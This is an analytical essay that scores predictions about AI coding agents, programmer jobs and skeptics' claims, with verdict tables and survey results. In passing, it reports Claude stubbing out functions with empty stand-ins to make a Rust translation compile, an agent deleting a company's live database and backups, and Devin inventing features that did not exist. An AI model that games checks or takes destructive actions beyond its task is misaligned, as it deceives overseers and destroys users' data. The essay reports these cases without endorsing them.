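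The team's biggest complaint was that they couldn't predict which tasks Devin would succeed at. When one of them asked it to put several apps on a hosting service in a way the service doesn't allow, Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that did not exist. Another team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, then gave up and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes.

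A programmer at Liquid AI got similar results when Devin went on general sale. In *Testing Devin* (2024), he describes spending $212 on ten tasks. Devin fully completed only the simplest task and partly completed one other. Together, the two trials had 4 full successes in 30 tasks, or 13%. That is close to Devin's launch score, but the tasks were different and both samples are small.

These results describe the Devin of 2024 and are a poor guide to current agents. Cognition reported in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. The company said Devin was good at clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It was weaker when requirements were vague or changed midway, and could not take on an ambiguous project from start to finish as a senior engineer would.

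Cognition sells Devin, so its admissions are stronger evidence than its merge rate. Customers may also have learned to give Devin only the tasks it does well, which would raise the rate even if the agent stayed the same.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

A project from May 2026 shows how much more agents can do now. Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Programmers using Zig manage much of the computer's memory by hand, and their mistakes caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

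In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he had Claude translate the whole program in 11 days. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and saved the result as a guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for errors in the change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and another made the corrections.

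Early on, the copies shared a folder and disrupted each other's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Each time, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. The translation initially produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Claude fixed those, then worked through the failing tests, and Sumner merged the new version after the full test suite passed on every type of computer that Bun supports.

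The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Sumner isn't a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company hadn't yet released. But outsiders can check part of his account. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files in it. He concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

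The project suited agents unusually well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the tests made more than a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Most engineering work has no such reference for checking the result. Sumner also knew the program thoroughly and supervised the agents for most of the 11 days.

He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but says that Bun would never have spent a year on it. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time. This case should not count as three lost jobs, because the agents did work that people would otherwise have left undone.

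### Do programmers get more done?

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI speeds up ordinary programming work. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

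Sixteen people working on familiar projects can't represent all programmers, and the tools have improved greatly since. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that returning participants took about 18% less time with AI and new ones about 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers didn't submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI may have helped most with those.

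The first trial's most lasting finding may be that programmers misjudged their own speed. Benioff's 30% figure could be a better measurement than their guesses, but he did not explain in those remarks how Salesforce got it.

Later studies show large increases in activity. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. The developers may not have accomplished twice as much, since an agent can split the same work into more requests.

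Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same group, it would be doing more than twice as much coding per release as before. Releases vary in size, so they are an imperfect measure too, but they are closer than coding activity to what an employer pays for. A 30% gain is much too small to let a company dispense with most of its programmers.

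Even a real productivity gain doesn't determine how many engineers a company employs. If its engineers became 30% more productive, a company could produce the same amount of software with 23% fewer of them, or keep them all and produce 30% more. The choice depends on how much more software its customers will pay for.

### What happened at Salesforce and Cognition

Benioff later said he had kept Salesforce's engineering headcount "mostly flat", at about 15,000, ITPro reported. If the 30% figure is right, about 11,500 of those engineers could have produced what all 15,000 did before.

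A company with a flat headcount may still be hiring to replace people who leave. If one in twenty of Salesforce's engineers left during the year, it would have had to hire 750 people to stay level. Enterprise DNA's *Salesforce Froze Engineering Hires. AI Did the Work* conflates a flat headcount with no hiring, using both "zero new engineering hires" and "zero net new engineers". Benioff's statement in the article that he was "not hiring more engineers" fits the second description better.

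In July 2025 Salesforce was hiring salespeople and staff to help customers use its products, but it planned to add no engineers, lawyers or customer service agents, according to Fortune (2025). In 2024 it had announced plans to hire 2,000 sales employees to meet demand for its AI tools. AI may therefore have changed the kinds of staff Salesforce employs more than the total number.

A company can hand over nearly all its coding to agents and still hire engineers, as Cognition has done. Devin, its own agent, commits 89% of the company's code and other agents commit the rest, according to Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026). In the same announcement, Cognition says it is "growing our team" and invites engineers to apply. It had just raised more than $1 billion and was expanding quickly, so it may simply have had more work than its agents and existing staff could do.

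### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

An employer's stated reason for cutting jobs is weak evidence of what AI did. A company may be cutting jobs because it hired too many people, lost customers, or needs money for data centres, but investors will usually prefer to hear that AI has made it more efficient. A company that sells AI has a further motive, because its cuts advertise the product, as with Salesforce's cuts to its support staff.

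The stated reason might still be true, but testing it requires knowing how many people the company would have employed without AI, and an announcement can't show that. Announcements also leave out people the company hires for other roles or rehires after the agents disappoint. They can miss job losses too, because a company that stops replacing people who leave may never announce it. A better test is to compare many employers, and to compare jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't.

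### A gap for the youngest workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, makes such a comparison using payroll records. In the 2026 update, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, which include programming, was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, the economic effect is substantial, and it fits the view that agents can do much of the work companies used to give to junior staff.

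But a 19% gap in one age group is far from the replacement of most programmers. The gap can also grow without any layoffs, if employers hire fewer beginners and keep their existing staff. This matters for scoring because Benioff predicted less hiring, while Schmidt predicted replacement.

Wu, a researcher unconnected with Cognition's chief executive, found no spike in unemployment among graduates. This is compatible with the payroll finding, because someone who would have become a programmer may take a different job or return to university. She would then be missing from the payrolls of exposed occupations without being unemployed. But Wu's result makes it less likely that AI has kept large numbers of graduates from finding any work.

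Remote work could also explain the gap. Most jobs that a language model can help with are done at a computer, so people can also do them from home. Employers may avoid hiring beginners for these jobs because beginners are harder to train remotely, or may give the work to experienced people in cheaper countries. Young workers in these jobs would then fall behind even if AI had no effect. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare jobs that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in how much of the work AI can do. Until they do so convincingly, AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but its share is unknown.

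Demand for some engineers grew over the same period. AI engineer was the fastest-growing job in the United States in 2025, according to LinkedIn figures in Fortune (2026). The title covers only a small part of the profession, so its growth doesn't show that programmers in general were safe.

### Verdicts on the five claims

Wu's claim was about the present, so it had to be true when it was made. On the narrow reading, Devin had to complete some real engineering tasks without help, and it solved 79 at launch. On the broad reading, it had to dependably do the range of work that a software engineer does. The Answer.AI trial shows that it fell far short of this in its first year. Devin has since become useful for well-specified work at many companies, but Cognition's own review lists large parts of the job that it could not do, so the broad claim is partly met.

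Garman's prediction is scored at the 24 months he stated, which ended in June 2026, because his alternative, "some amount of time," sets no deadline. Cognition cites a Microsoft study in which engineers already spent only 20% of their time writing code, so "not coding" has to mean more than mostly doing other work. The narrow reading is that most developers leave most of their code to AI. It gets no verdict because GitHub's figures for agents cover pull requests, not developers, and there is no reliable count of developers. The broad reading, that most developers write no code at all, was not true by the deadline.

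The narrow reading of Zuckerberg's prediction comes from his remark to investors. It requires that by the end of 2025 someone could build an agent that codes about as well as a mid-level engineer when a person directs it. The best evidence is that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had by his own account stopped writing code by then. He has a stake in the product, but one good example is enough to support a claim about capability. The broad reading requires that Meta and its competitors had an agent that could replace a mid-level engineer on a team. Cognition still called Devin "junior at execution" that November. Agents have since taken over much of such an engineer's coding, but people still set the goals and review the results, so this reading is partly met.

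Benioff's narrow claim, that Salesforce would not increase its number of engineers in 2025, came true on time. On the broad reading, Salesforce would hire no engineers at all, even to replace those who left. A "mostly flat" headcount makes that unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Benioff also had the power to make the prediction come true, so it is weak evidence of his skill as a forecaster and doesn't count towards calibration.

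The year Schmidt gave for his prediction ended in April 2026. Read broadly, the prediction required employers to have replaced the vast majority of programmers, and the employment figures show nothing close to that. Read narrowly, it required only that AI was good enough for employers to do so if they wished. The Bun project shows that one expert with agents can sometimes do the work of several people, but it depended on his supervision and an exceptionally complete set of tests. The unpredictable failures that Rabanser and colleagues measured up to mid-2026 also make it implausible that most programmers were dispensable by then. LatestLY later reported that Schmidt himself described the best programmers as directors of AI systems who were becoming more valuable.

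His "we believe" counts as 50% or 70%, like "I think", so his penalty is 0.25 or 0.49 whether the prediction is read narrowly or broadly. Zuckerberg's "probably" gets a penalty of 0.09 on the narrow reading. Garman's "possible" is as weak as "may", so the penalty for his miss on the broad reading is between 0.09 and 0.49.

| Speaker | Date | Deadline | Hedge | Narrow verdict | Broad verdict | Delay ratio |
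|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu (Devin is an AI software engineer) | March 2024 | immediate | none | met on time | partly met | – |
| Garman (most developers are not coding) | June 2024 | June 2026 | "it's possible" | no verdict | not met so far | broad: above 1.1, still open |
| Benioff (Salesforce hires no engineers) | December 2024 | end of 2025 | plan | met on time | no verdict | narrow: 1 |
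| Zuckerberg (AI mid-level engineer) | January 2025 | end of 2025 | "probably" | met on time | partly met | narrow: 1 or less; broad: above 1.7, still open |
| Schmidt (AI replaces most programmers) | April 2025 | April 2026 | "we believe" | not met so far | not met so far | about 1.5, still open |

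## How do the skeptics' claims fare under the same rules?

Skeptics who predicted that agents would still be unreliable at the end of 2025 were mostly right. Those who said that language models could never do something fared worse, because newer models often did it.

### Marcus's list for 2025

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 in *Review of past predictions* and sorted them into high, medium and low confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct.

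That is 94%, a good record for claims made with high confidence, but it slightly overstates Marcus's accuracy. In nine of these predictions he said that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits or low profits, and predicting continuity is usually safer than predicting change. Some predictions also overlap. He predicted separately that generative AI would lack reliability, that it would hallucinate, that it would make reasoning errors and that agents would be far from reliable. Closely linked statements count as one claim, so these are closer to one success than four.

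His forecast about agents allowed for exceptions in "very narrow use cases". Read narrowly, it meant that agents would often fail in some ordinary uses, and they did. In March, *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025) described disappointed customers and Manus's reliability problems. In August, Fortune's *From OpenAI to Nvidia researchers agree AI agents have a long way* (2025) reported much the same view at a summit whose speakers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Nvidia. On TheAgentCompany's simulated office tasks, Google's Gemini failed 61.7% of the time even with credit for partly finished work, according to Futurism's *Agents Washed*. GPT-4o failed 91.4% of the time, but it was already an old model.

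On the broad reading, Marcus predicted that agents would fail often in nearly all ordinary uses. Programming is the hard case for that forecast, because it is not a very narrow use and coding agents were popular by the end of 2025. But Cognition reported that its customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests that year, so about a third of the agent's work went unused. Programmers could tolerate that because they reviewed the code. Their use of agents would have refuted a prediction that agents would be useless. But an agent with Devin's record would be far from reliable on its own, so Marcus's forecast held on both readings.

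He also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025, and probably less than 5%. This held easily. One of his readers pointed out that even 5% to 10% would be massive for a single year, so the prediction took little skill.

Marcus predicted with medium confidence that companies would keep experimenting with AI but remain tentative about using it in production. Deloitte's finding that 11% of organisations had agents in production fits that prediction. But Marcus was writing about AI in general, for which "tentative" is too vague to score.

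### Ten tasks and a bet on 2027

One prediction on the list refers to a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expects rapid progress. They agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film and explain its plot; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
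| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible. They can count a task even if nobody has built a product for it, as long as it would require no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, as long as the result isn't ten completely separate systems.

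Brundage's side of the bet is harder than "eight out of ten" may sound, because three of the tasks demand prize-winning work with little or no human involvement. If AI mastered the other seven and none of these three, Marcus would still win. A reader commenting on the announcement made a similar objection, that the prize-level tasks go well beyond what he would expect of AGI.

This explains some forecasts that seem inconsistent. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page showed a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would convert proofs. By October 2025, Marcus's chance was 85.5%, according to Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*.

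The judges will not rule until the deadline, so there is only indirect evidence, which is strongest for mathematics. In January 2026 the computer scientist Josef Urban reported that language models had converted a large part of a topology textbook into about 130,000 lines of checkable proofs in two weeks. The bet's test is harder, requiring a perfect score on 20 papers from different areas.

In programming, the Bun translation was more than fifty times as long as the bet requires, but the agents had expert supervision and an existing program to copy, and the result had bugs. For legal briefs, freeCodeCamp's *That's embarrassing* gives a running total of 1,633 court filings with hallucinated material by mid-June 2026. That suggests the problem is common among lawyers and litigants who use AI, but they may not have used the best systems or checked the output. The film, novel and video game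 tasks need direct tests on the bet's terms. The judges would have to decide whether a discovery counts as Nobel-calibre.

Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, so one system had to solve five to refute him. If the three prize-level tasks were out of reach that year, that system would have had to solve five of the other seven. Success at the programming task was unlikely, given Cognition's own account of Devin's limits, and Urban's project had only just begun to show what was possible with proofs. The prediction held in the narrow sense that nobody had shown that a system could do five of the tasks.

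On the broad reading, the claim is that no system could have done five of the tasks, even with the money and labour that the bet allows. Nobody ran that test in 2025, so the claim can't be scored. Marcus's remark that he "wouldn't be shocked" if no task were reliably solved can't be scored either. In his own review, he wrote that no system solved more than four "or maybe any", so even he was unsure whether any had been solved.

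The prediction was not especially bold, because traders on a prediction market copied in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that any AI would solve more than four tasks in 2025.

### Thirty-seven percent after a hundred steps

Marcus's claims about 2025 could be true even if agents became reliable in 2026. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more general argument in talks in 2023. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. LeCun assumed that each token has some probability e of making the answer wrong. If errors are independent and never corrected, an answer of n tokens has a (1−e)^n chance of being correct. With 99% accuracy per token, that is about 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. He concluded that models of this kind were doomed without a major redesign.

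LeCun's formula was about a model's words, but people soon applied it to an agent's actions, as in Marcus's example of twenty steps. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on whether errors are independent and permanent and whether the error rate e stays the same.

An agent's errors are not independent. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right on average, but all its errors fall in one task out of ten, where it gets a tenth of the steps wrong. It will complete about 90% of its 100-step tasks. Yao and colleagues found this kind of clustering when they tested GPT-4o.

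The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its errors, its chance of completing a task of n steps becomes (1−e(1−c))^n. With an error rate of 1% and nine in ten errors repaired, the agent completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, but at 1,000 steps its success rate is back to 37%. Repair therefore makes much longer tasks possible, but some limit remains unless the agent makes fewer errors or catches more of them.

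The Bun translation shows how much repair can reduce errors. Claude's first version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, or one for every 33 lines of the original program. If those errors had been permanent, a project of that size would have been hopeless. After the repairs, there were 19 known faults, or one for every 28,000 lines. The comparison is rough, since one mistake can trigger many compiler errors and some faults may still be undiscovered.

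Bun's agents had a compiler and a test suite to find their mistakes, so the project can't refute a claim about a model working alone. Reasoning models come closer to refuting it. DeepSeek's R1 learned to revisit its earlier steps while writing an answer, with no outside tool, so a model that writes one token at a time can sometimes return to a correct path.

Some errors still can't be repaired. In April 2026 Jer Crane, who runs the car-rental software company PocketOS, gave an agent a routine task in a test environment and went to lunch. According to freeCodeCamp, the agent ran into a credential problem and, in nine seconds, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored in the same place. In Penrose's bookkeeping test, the errors could have been repaired, but the models didn't notice them.

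The error rate hasn't stayed constant either. An agent that can't repair its errors has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Agents have improved in roughly this way. In METR's tests, the length of the tasks they can finish half the time has grown from minutes to hours. But the error rate can rise within a single run, because an early mistake like AutoGPT's imagined upload makes later ones more likely.

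LeCun's argument is wrong if it means that language models cannot produce long, correct work without a redesign, but it still stands if it means only that a model working alone will always become less accurate as its answers get longer, however well companies train it. Some of the best evidence for this narrower claim comes from tests of planning.

### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued for years that language models can't plan by themselves. His best-known test uses a puzzle called Blocksworld. The model receives two arrangements of stacked blocks and has to list the moves that turn one into the other, moving one block at a time. A program then carries out the plan, which gets no credit if it contains an illegal move, even if it looks sensible.

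In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2023 study by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, GPT-4 produced correct plans for an average of about 12% of problems across several puzzles. The researchers also renamed the actions in Blocksworld, so that picking up a block might become "attack", but kept the logic the same. GPT-4 solved almost none of these problems, apparently because it had relied on familiar wording.

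In a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that the models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification", but recommended using them to propose plans for a separate program to check. When the checker sent its objections back to GPT-4, the model solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds. So Kambhampati did not rule out capable agents, but expected them to need an outside check. Companies later built coding agents that use such a check, running a program's tests after every change.

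Reasoning models made it much harder to defend the claim that language models can't plan on their own. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, which the researchers called a "quantum improvement". But it solved only about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, and it gave impossible plans for more than half of the problems that had no solution.

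In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested newer models on harder puzzles from a planning competition (*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*). GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the puzzles still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than in earlier tests.

Kambhampati can fairly reply that his 2024 paper was about ordinary language models and that o1 is a new kind, trained specifically to reason. His claim still stands if it covers only ordinary models, but GPT-5 overturned it if it covers any language model that works alone. LAMA still has an advantage for some purposes because its search cannot produce an illegal move.

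### A model alone and a model with tools

Much of the argument between optimists and skeptics comes from switching between talking about a model alone and talking about an agent. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter says a system that can't reliably count the letters in a word isn't AI. Another replies that models read words in chunks rather than letters, and that they now write a short program to count. The first commenter may be right about a model alone, and the second about an agent.

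Optimists made predictions about agents, which have tools, so a failure by an unaided model doesn't refute them. Kambhampati's claim was about unaided models, so a success with tools doesn't refute it either.

Claims about models alone have also gone out of date quickly. Benjamin Todd gives two examples in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. In January 2020 Marcus listed easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and took them as a sign that researchers should consider different approaches. Two years later GPT-3 could solve most of them. Marcus then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and the next model solved most of those. His lists were accurate when he wrote them, but they were poor evidence of what later models couldn't do.

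Marcus's view that nobody can build reliable agents without solving hallucination is also a "cannot" claim. In 2025 he added that agents need common sense and sound reasoning. He told Newport that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that the technology would never deliver what they had promised. These statements are linked closely enough to count as one claim. Coding agents weaken his reasoning, because a test suite can catch invented functions even if the model still produces them. But people still have to supervise these agents, so for now the claim stands.

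### Two audits of skeptics

Dan Luu saw the Reddit list of Ed Zitron's failed predictions but couldn't tell whether its author had picked the worst ones, so he checked Zitron's record. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He threw out predictions that ChatGPT had misread and those that no event could disprove.

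Luu found Zitron "wrong on roughly everything". For example, Zitron said that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron's claim most relevant to agents was his 2024 argument that hallucinations were as rare as they would ever be, so AI could not improve further. Rabanser and colleagues measured large gains in accuracy after early 2024, which disproves the claim. Luu also thought it was wrong at the time, since a programmer could already run a model in a loop until its code passed the tests.

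Luu's examples are persuasive because readers can check many of them against company accounts. His method is weaker as a measure of Zitron's overall accuracy, because a chatbot chose the sample and one person judged it. Luu says he almost certainly made several errors, and he corrected one after a reader noticed that a prediction he had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

Luu also objects to Zitron's certainty. He would read some of Zitron's wording as expressing 99.9999% confidence or higher, and a forecaster that sure should almost never be wrong. Zitron gave no such numbers, but someone who calls a forecast absurd is claiming more than a 70% chance that it will fail.

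When Zitron's defenders ask about the AI enthusiasts who were wrong, Luu answers that the enthusiasts' errors don't make Zitron any less wrong. That is true, but his audit has no comparable set of predictions to compare Zitron's with. His earlier review of futurists doesn't provide one, because he chose those predictions by reading whole books and most had nothing to do with agents.

In a much larger audit, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Dave Goldblatt drew 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts published since May 2022 and scored them as of March 2, 2026. Where evidence existed, he judged Marcus right more often than wrong, and most accurate about specific technical faults.

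No person checked the verdicts. Claude scored the individual claims from its own judgement and saved neither reasons nor sources. ChatGPT separately scored 164 broader themes, using documents published by AI companies. Goldblatt conceded on Hacker News that the only evidence for any single verdict was "Claude said so", and that he had no good answer to the problem of a language model judging claims about language models. He suggested relying on the patterns instead. Of the 120 claims about hallucination, 57% were judged to be supported by the evidence, and of the 63 claims about a financial bubble, 41% were judged to be contradicted by it.

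The patterns have problems too. One commenter found that many of the "supported" claims were obvious or mere opinions, such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Such claims raise the success rate, just as truisms lower an average Brier score. Repetition also distorts the rate, since 120 claims about hallucination may be a handful of claims made many times. Another commenter suggested marking down true claims that Marcus used to support a false conclusion, but the dataset can't do this because it scores each claim separately.

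Some verdicts may also have changed since the dataset ends in March. On November 5, 2026, Marcus wrote that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". If he is right, the dataset underrates his accuracy on that subject. For now, it is best used as an index of what he wrote, and his accuracy has to be judged from claims that people have checked.

### A decade of agents and a wave of cancellations

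Some cautious forecasts have years left to run. Karpathy predicted a "decade" of agents on a podcast in October 2025. By an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern, and he said current ones lacked several things, including the ability to keep learning from experience. He thought fixing this would take about ten years. The forecast comes due in 2035, though it would fail earlier if agents soon worked like capable employees across many jobs.

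Programming changed faster than this might suggest. In January 2026 Karpathy wrote on X that within a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to leaving about 80% to agents. In February he added that coding agents had basically started working only in December. He still saw them make subtle conceptual mistakes, as a hasty junior programmer might. This doesn't contradict his forecast, which covers far more than code, but it shows how quickly a well-informed person's view of agents could become outdated.

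Marcus also praised a coding agent. His post "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM" is about Claude Code, according to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, an automated digest of AI news. The praise partly fits his earlier views, because he has long wanted "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with conventional programs, and he predicted that they would become more prominent in 2025. A commenter on Goldblatt's dataset argues that coding agents are such systems, because the model proposes a solution and ordinary software tests it. If so, their success supports both the optimists' predictions about agents and Marcus's view that models need conventional software.

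In mid-2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that businesses would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and security risks, Futurism reported. A generous reading puts the deadline at the end of 2027. Whoever scores the forecast will have to count projects, including those that companies quietly abandon, and decide whether to include projects that began after the forecast. Gartner described most of the projects as early experiments. Companies expect to drop many experiments, so 40% could be a normal rate for a new technology and need not mean that agents had failed.

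### Which claims contradict each other?

Many of the optimistic and skeptical claims are compatible. The table compares six pairs, using the broad reading of Weil's prediction and the narrow reading of Altman's.

| Optimistic claim | Skeptical claim | Can both be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: the first agents join the workforce in 2025 | Marcus: agents are far from reliable in 2025 | yes | both right |
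| Weil: people routinely leave errands to ChatGPT in 2025 | Marcus: agents are far from reliable in 2025 | no | Marcus right |
| @kimmonismus: Manus replaces half of white-collar jobs within six months | Marcus: AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce in 2025 | no | Marcus right |
| Schmidt: AI replaces most programmers by April 2026 | Zitron: AI cannot improve beyond its 2024 level | no | both wrong |
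| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | Karpathy: agents need a decade | yes | Amodei late at Anthropic; Karpathy not yet due |
| Brundage: AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Marcus: AI can do fewer than eight | no | not yet due |

Events have settled two pairs of directly contradictory predictions in one side's favour, and Marcus was right both times. In each pair, the optimist predicted a large change within a year and Marcus predicted that it wouldn't happen.

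The optimists did better when skeptics claimed that something was impossible. Chen guessed that the next generation of models might make agents work, which contradicts the broad reading of LeCun's argument. Chen was right if he meant that agents would finish some long tasks reliably. Schmidt and Zitron were both wrong, because AI improved a great deal but did not replace most programmers.

### Scoring dated and undated claims

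Marcus used "will" in his high-confidence predictions, so they count as probabilities of 100% or 90%. Each one that came true gets a penalty of 0 or 0.01. LeCun, Kambhampati and Zitron didn't hedge their claims either, so any reading of them that proved false gets a penalty of 1 or 0.81.

Dated and undated claims should be averaged separately. Events can never prove an undated "cannot" claim right, so including one can only worsen a skeptic's score.

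These are the claims with a date:

| Speaker | Date | Deadline | Hedge | Narrow verdict | Broad verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus (agents are far from reliable) | January 2025 | end of 2025 | "high confidence" | held to its deadline | held to its deadline | – |
| Marcus (no system solves more than four of the ten tasks) | January 2025 | end of 2025 | "high confidence" | held to its deadline | no verdict | – |
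| Marcus (no task is reliably solved) | January 2025 | end of 2025 | "wouldn't be shocked" | no verdict | no verdict | – |
| Marcus (AI replaces less than 10% of the workforce) | January 2025 | end of 2025 | "high confidence" | held to its deadline | held to its deadline | – |
| Marcus (use in production stays tentative) | January 2025 | end of 2025 | "medium confidence" | held to its deadline | too vague to score | – |
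| Marcus (AI can do fewer than eight of the ten tasks) | December 2024 | end of 2027 | bet | not yet due | not yet due | – |
| Gartner (businesses cancel over 40% of agent projects) | mid-2025 | narrow: end of 2027; broad: start of 2027 | none | not yet due | not yet due | – |
| Karpathy (agents need a decade) | October 2025 | about 2035 | "about" | not yet due | not yet due | – |

These are the "cannot" claims without a date:

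| Speaker | Date | Deadline | Hedge | Narrow verdict | Broad verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun (errors compound in long answers) | 2023 | none | none | still standing without a deadline | overturned | – |
| Kambhampati (language models cannot plan by themselves) | 2024 | none | none | still standing without a deadline | overturned | – |
| Zitron (AI cannot improve beyond its 2024 level) | 2024 | none | none | overturned | overturned | – |
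| Marcus (no reliable agents without solving hallucination) | 2025 | none | none | still standing without a deadline | still standing without a deadline | – |

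## Who did better when forecasts came with numbers?

Altman and Amodei never put a percentage on their predictions, but hundreds of less famous forecasters gave numbers. Those who expected rapid progress came close on most of the test scores AI reached in 2025, while more cautious groups tended to guess too low. Even the optimistic forecasters expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

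### Why calibration needs numbers

Calibration can be checked for quantities as well as for yes-or-no events, as long as each forecast comes with a range. If a forecaster is 80% sure of each of her ranges, about four in five should contain the answer. A single best guess shows how far off she was, but not her confidence.

Marcus labeled his predictions as high, medium or low confidence but gave no percentages. Readers can therefore check whether his high-confidence predictions came true more often than the others, but not whether they came true as often as he expected.

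### A survey about 2025

The website AI Digest ran a forecasting survey with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. The organisers, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, promoted it on X, through a mailing list and among people they knew, and had 421 respondents after filtering the data (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Some well-known forecasters had shared their own answers, which may have drawn their followers to the survey.

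The respondents were not representative of the public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of them had five years of it or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

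Five questions were about the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. The benchmarks were the computer-use test OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, FrontierMath and RE-Bench. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked for errors. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and FrontierMath has hundreds of very hard mathematics problems. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. The survey also included questions about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and about the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem.

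The table compares the median forecast with the no-change rule, which predicts that everything will stay at its starting level:

| Quantity | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of the median | Error of the no-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 25.9 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
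| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 38.7 points |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
| Americans naming technology | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

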